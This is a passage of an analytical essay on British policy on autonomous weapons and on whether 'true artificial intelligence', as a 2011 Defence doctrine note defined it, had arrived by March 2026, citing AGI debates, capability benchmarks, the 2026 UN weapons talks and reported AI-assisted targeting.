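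The ministry changed its position in June 2022 with a policy on military artificial intelligence called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. Under this policy, weapons that identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". A person can provide it by supervising the weapon as it operates or by setting its limits beforehand, which is close to what Burt had told Flynn. The requirement concerns what people do, so it applies equally to a simple homing weapon and to a machine that thinks like a human, and it does not depend on any forecast of artificial intelligence. However, it is vague, since "involvement" is a looser word than the "control" that Astor and Burt had promised, and the policy leaves the ministry to judge what each context requires.

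A second Lords committee, under Lord Lisvane, spent most of 2023 studying artificial intelligence in weapons and reported on 1 December. According to UK Defence Journal's *Government cautioned over use of AI in warfare*, the committee recommended that the government adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapons because it no longer had one. The committee was open to either a binding treaty or non-binding measures. *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, records that the committee also said the government must ensure human control "at all stages of a system's lifecycle". The group thought the report useful but "hardly radical", and noted that the committee's members all came from the country's political and security establishment.

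The government replied in February 2024 and would not adopt a definition. Computer Weekly reported that in the Lords debate that April, some peers wanted much more caution, while others wanted less restraint so that Britain could get ahead of its adversaries.

The armed forces meanwhile began to use the word "autonomous", which DCDC had tried to restrict. In June 2024 the Royal Air Force published a strategy for drones that fly alongside crewed aircraft, and defined them as systems that "demonstrate autonomous behaviour", according to Drone Wars UK's *An Overview of British Drone and Drone Development Programmes*. The RAF wants them to be an integral part of the force by 2030. Under the 2011 and 2017 definitions, these would be automated aircraft. The government's Defence Investment Plan goes further, and the defence think tank RUSI titled an article about it *The UK's Defence Investment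 Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*.

### The UN talks in late 2026

Burt told Griffith in 2013 that the right place to discuss these weapons was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members have added protocols on particular arms, such as blinding lasers. States began discussing them there and were still doing so when the convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026.

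A clear majority at first backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. But the conference works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how states cut the text back on the last night. By two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the majority had given up on a guaranteed treaty and offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions. An hour and a half later, the draft had "elaborate" in place of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

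Løvold plainly sympathises with the treaty's supporters, but news reports agree on the outcome. The Associated Press's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) describes it as a softened agreement to talk for two more years. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the 128 countries will continue talks until 2028. They have not settled what the instrument will contain or whether it will be binding. Løvold expects states that want binding rules to pursue them outside the convention.

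## Did true artificial intelligence arrive by March 2026?

The period covered by DCDC's estimate ended on 30 March 2026. DCDC gave no test for whether true artificial intelligence had arrived, but its note contains three standards that a machine might meet. The answer depends on which standard a reader applies.

| Standard | Paragraphs | Met by 30 March 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "A similar or greater capacity to think like a human" | 623 | Disputed, but probably not |
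| Understanding higher-level intent, with a human's grasp of the situation | 205 and 206 | No |
| The judgement that distinction and proportionality require | 508 | Nobody had shown it |

### The case that machines could think like humans

About eight weeks before the deadline, the academics Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that human-level AI already existed in the form of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Johnson, who described their comment for the University of California, reports that they looked for breadth (ability in many domains) and depth (strong performance within each).

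Chen and his colleagues sorted the evidence into tiers of difficulty. The lowest was the Turing test. In a study at their own university in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they chose the real humans. In the AGI-09 survey, the median estimate of when AI would have an even chance of passing the test was 2040. The next tier covered gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. They thought the best models had reached both tiers. They did not require the top tier, revolutionary scientific discovery, because hardly any person achieves it either.

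Their main argument was that fairness requires judging machines as we judge people, by conversation and problem-solving. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a blog for philosophers, quotes them as saying that when we assess other people "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads". By that standard, a model that invents facts should not fail for that reason alone, since people confidently misremember things. This fits paragraph 623 quite well, because DCDC compared the machine with a human and did not require it to be free of error.

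Some people in the industry agreed. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, as suggesting that some models had already reached a kind of artificial general intelligence. She compared the coding ability of the company's model, Claude, with that of its top engineers. Her comparison is evidence of very high ability in only one skill, and she has a commercial interest in the claim.

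### The case that they could not

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replied that Chen and his colleagues had confused test scores with intelligence. They said "general" originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. Developers now train models on the tests themselves or on very similar material, so a model that scores high may not do well at anything else. The three cited medical research in which models answered correctly even when key information was missing, but gave unstable answers when the questions changed slightly.

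They also cite a forecast that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. The forecast is weaker evidence, because firms can be slow to adopt a capable machine.

Later events have probably weakened their argument about open problems the most. They played down AI solutions to some of the open problems collected by Paul Erdős, arguing that the models were recombining known techniques and that some of the problems were merely obscure. In November 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's newest public model had solved two open problems in theoretical physics. These results came about seven months after the deadline, so they do not show what a model could do in March, but they make it harder to argue that this kind of technology can never do more than recombine known techniques.

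*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) takes the more extreme position that artificial general intelligence is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems its builders would have to model. If so, it would not have arrived however long DCDC's window had been. But this argument is little help in deciding how close the models of March 2026 had come to it.

The most useful measurement for this question comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines artificial general intelligence as AI whose thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as an educated adult's. Psychologists have long divided human cognition into broad abilities and written tests for each, and the paper adapts those tests for machines. Each of ten abilities is worth up to ten points, and a total of 100 means artificial general intelligence.

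| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total rose by about twelve points a year. At that pace, a model released in March 2026 would have scored in the sixties. This estimate is rough, but it could be many points too low and the score would still be under 100.

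### Breadth and memory

Much of the disagreement is about whether great strength in some areas can make up for gaps in others. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero for storing new long-term memories. Chen and his colleagues would point out that no individual can do everything. But a well-educated adult who could never learn anything new would be considered medically impaired.

Memory is probably a bigger gap than its ten points suggest. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights because a system that scores 90 per cent on speed and nothing on memory storage still gets nine points for speed. He asks whether a machine that keeps nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent. He writes that many models "fake persistence" by rereading very long records or looking things up.

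David Duffy, a commenter on the Daily Nous post, disagreed. He compared the models' lapses to neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory, and did not think such a deficit stops anyone from being generally intelligent. His argument is reasonable under paragraph 623, where the only requirement is a capacity to think. The deficit would matter more on the long missions DCDC had in mind, where a drone would have to learn what was normal in a district and notice when it changed.

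*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues that thought is a matter of degree and that people differ in it too, so a model's failure on a very large logic puzzle does not prove that it cannot think. This is persuasive, but it also undermines the idea of an arrival date, because somebody would have to choose how much thought is enough.

### Long, open-ended work

Models did much worse on long tasks than on exam questions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's coding agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, finished research work without human help.

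EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures for March, the month of the deadline, and for October:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In March, the agents failed at or needed help with more than three-quarters of the tasks that would take a person a morning. Even in October, their success depended heavily on the type of work. It was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's view that humans were still central to AI development. The success rates are OpenAI's estimates of its own products' performance, but the company had little reason to understate it.

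The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that when Epoch's Anson Ho tried to have AI do his job in February, it failed every task. By October the leading models scored 65 per cent on a wider set of Epoch's tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. In November Hong tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

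Most people would not meet Epoch's standard either, so the result does not prove that the models fell short of ordinary human thought. It is stronger evidence about their reliability, because models that topped Epoch's index of benchmark results still could not do an analyst's work well enough more than seven months after the deadline. According to Mowshowitz, even Ethan Mollick, a business professor who had set Anthropic's November model some very ambitious projects, called it "almost" artificial general intelligence, or "jagged AGI". If that description was right in November, it is hard to argue that artificial general intelligence had arrived by March.

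### Whether a different kind of intelligence counts

In paragraph 623, "think like a human" could mean thinking as well as a human does or thinking in the same way, and no test score can resolve the ambiguity.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued in a comment on Daily Nous that behaviour alone can never prove intelligence. A big enough table of stored answers could in principle handle any typed conversation, but nobody would call the table intelligent. When a person answers well, we also know that a human brain produced the answer, and Maudlin thought it reasonable to consider that. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism, a theory of mind on which consistent intelligent behaviour is enough, so readers who reject functionalism need not accept the argument's conclusion.

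Chen and his colleagues themselves described the new machines as "both more alien and more human than anyone imagined". If paragraph 623 is about how a machine thinks, the word "alien" implies that true artificial intelligence had not arrived, however well the models performed. If it is about performance, the models had come close in some areas but not in others.

By writing "similar or greater", DCDC also assumed that minds can be ranked on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions that assumption. It is hard to maintain for a model that beats most people at mathematics but cannot remember what happened the day before. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes the scientist Terrence Sejnowski asking of chatbots, "if it's not human intelligence, what is the nature of their intelligence?"

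*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues formally that a forecast of general intelligence has no precise meaning until someone specifies the tasks. This is a fair criticism of paragraph 623. Paragraph 508 is easier to assess because DCDC named distinction and proportionality as the tasks.

### Intent and situational understanding

The second standard comes from DCDC's definition of an autonomous system. By March 2026, coding agents could do something like the first part, which concerns intent. A researcher could describe a goal, and the agent would plan the steps and carry them out.

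Critics of the *Nature* comment objected that models have no goals of their own. Chen and his colleagues accepted this and compared the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Will Conner, a commenter on Daily Nous, thought the reply far too brief for such a serious objection. The dispute hardly affects paragraph 205, because a commander gives the aircraft its goal and would not want it to set its own.

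The models did not meet the rest of the definition. An autonomous system must be able to act without depending on human oversight, and OpenAI's figures for March show how often its agents still needed a person. Those agents were also working with software, where most of what they need to know is available as text, whereas a drone must make sense of a street from video. GPT-5 scored four out of ten for visual processing and four for working memory, which includes keeping track of spaces and following long videos. These results are far from what DCDC wanted, which was responses "indistinguishable from, or even superior to" those of a manned aircraft.

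### Judgement in targeting

The US-led air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026, a month before the deadline. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), American forces reportedly used Palantir's Maven Smart System, together with Claude, to identify priority targets and help select munitions. Senior officials gave AI much of the credit for the campaign's speed and scale. Claude, a general-purpose model, was thus contributing to decisions that DCDC had thought would need artificial intelligence.

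This is the best evidence that the third standard had been reached, but the fact that commanders found the system useful does not show that its judgement was sound. Some critics blamed over-reliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths. Human Rights Watch found that four digital tools used in Gaza, some of them AI-based, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

Human Rights Watch says AI may weaken legal judgement even when a person makes the final decision. People tend to defer to a machine's output, and they often cannot see how it reached a result or that the data behind it were poor. An officer may then apply the law correctly to a false picture of the target. The organisation wants a moratorium on targeting with AI, so it has reason to stress the dangers, but they would trouble a careful commander too.

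Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment that points to a similar weakness in a very different task, rating the reliability of news sources. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people often withheld a firm judgement, while language models gave confident answers even when the material included warnings about the uncertainty. The law of armed conflict requires an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian to presume that he is, and a targeting system that rarely registered doubt would rarely apply that rule.

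DCDC had also made legality depend on showing that the control system could weigh principles such as proportionality properly. Human Rights Watch argues that militaries were adopting AI faster than they could test it, and that simulations and trials only partly show how such a system will behave. So even if some model could weigh proportionality properly in March 2026, its owners would have struggled to prove it.

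Speed adds to the difficulty. In Estonia in 2025, British forces tested a prototype called Project ASGARD, which they said cut the time needed to find and strike a target from hours or days to minutes. DCDC had defended automatic guns for troops under rocket fire, who cannot control how much time they have. An army that chooses to attack faster creates its own shortage of time, and Human Rights Watch is right that this should not excuse it from checking the target.

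### Weapons that did not wait

Weapons that select targets by themselves came into use without true artificial intelligence. Human Rights Watch lists Ukraine's Saker Scout, Russia's Lancet, and Israel's Harpy and SkyStriker as autonomous weapons with AI in their critical functions. It also lists the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which forces of Libya's Government of National Accord reportedly used. That government dissolved in 2021, so any such use happened about five years before the estimate's window closed in March 2026.

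The list shows what the weapons can do, but not how often their operators let them choose targets. Under DCDC's definitions, all of them would be automated or somewhere between automated and autonomous, because none understands its surroundings as a human does. The Harpy, which homes in on radar, also fits DCDC's exception for easily distinguished targets. A drone that looks for vehicles on a crowded battlefield is much closer to the case that DCDC expected would have to wait for artificial intelligence.

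### Two side predictions

The UK Ministry of Defence note correctly predicted that civilian industry would lead. Paragraph 625 advised readers to look to the commercial sector for disruptive technology, except perhaps in space, and the language models that American forces used in war in 2026 came from that sector. The note's example was Japanese care systems for the elderly, but the advance came through chatbots. Its narrower forecast of early breakthroughs in self-aware machines remains unproven.

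Joint Doctrine Note 2/11 predicted in paragraph 602 that machines would learn to recognise difficult objects, such as a person in a crowd or a particular vehicle in a queue of traffic, over the next two epochs (by the end of 2020 or 2025). British police were using live facial recognition on crowds before 2020, so the prediction was broadly right for cameras on the ground. Recognising the same person from an aircraft is harder, particularly if he does not want to be found, and recognising him would not establish whether it is lawful to attack him.
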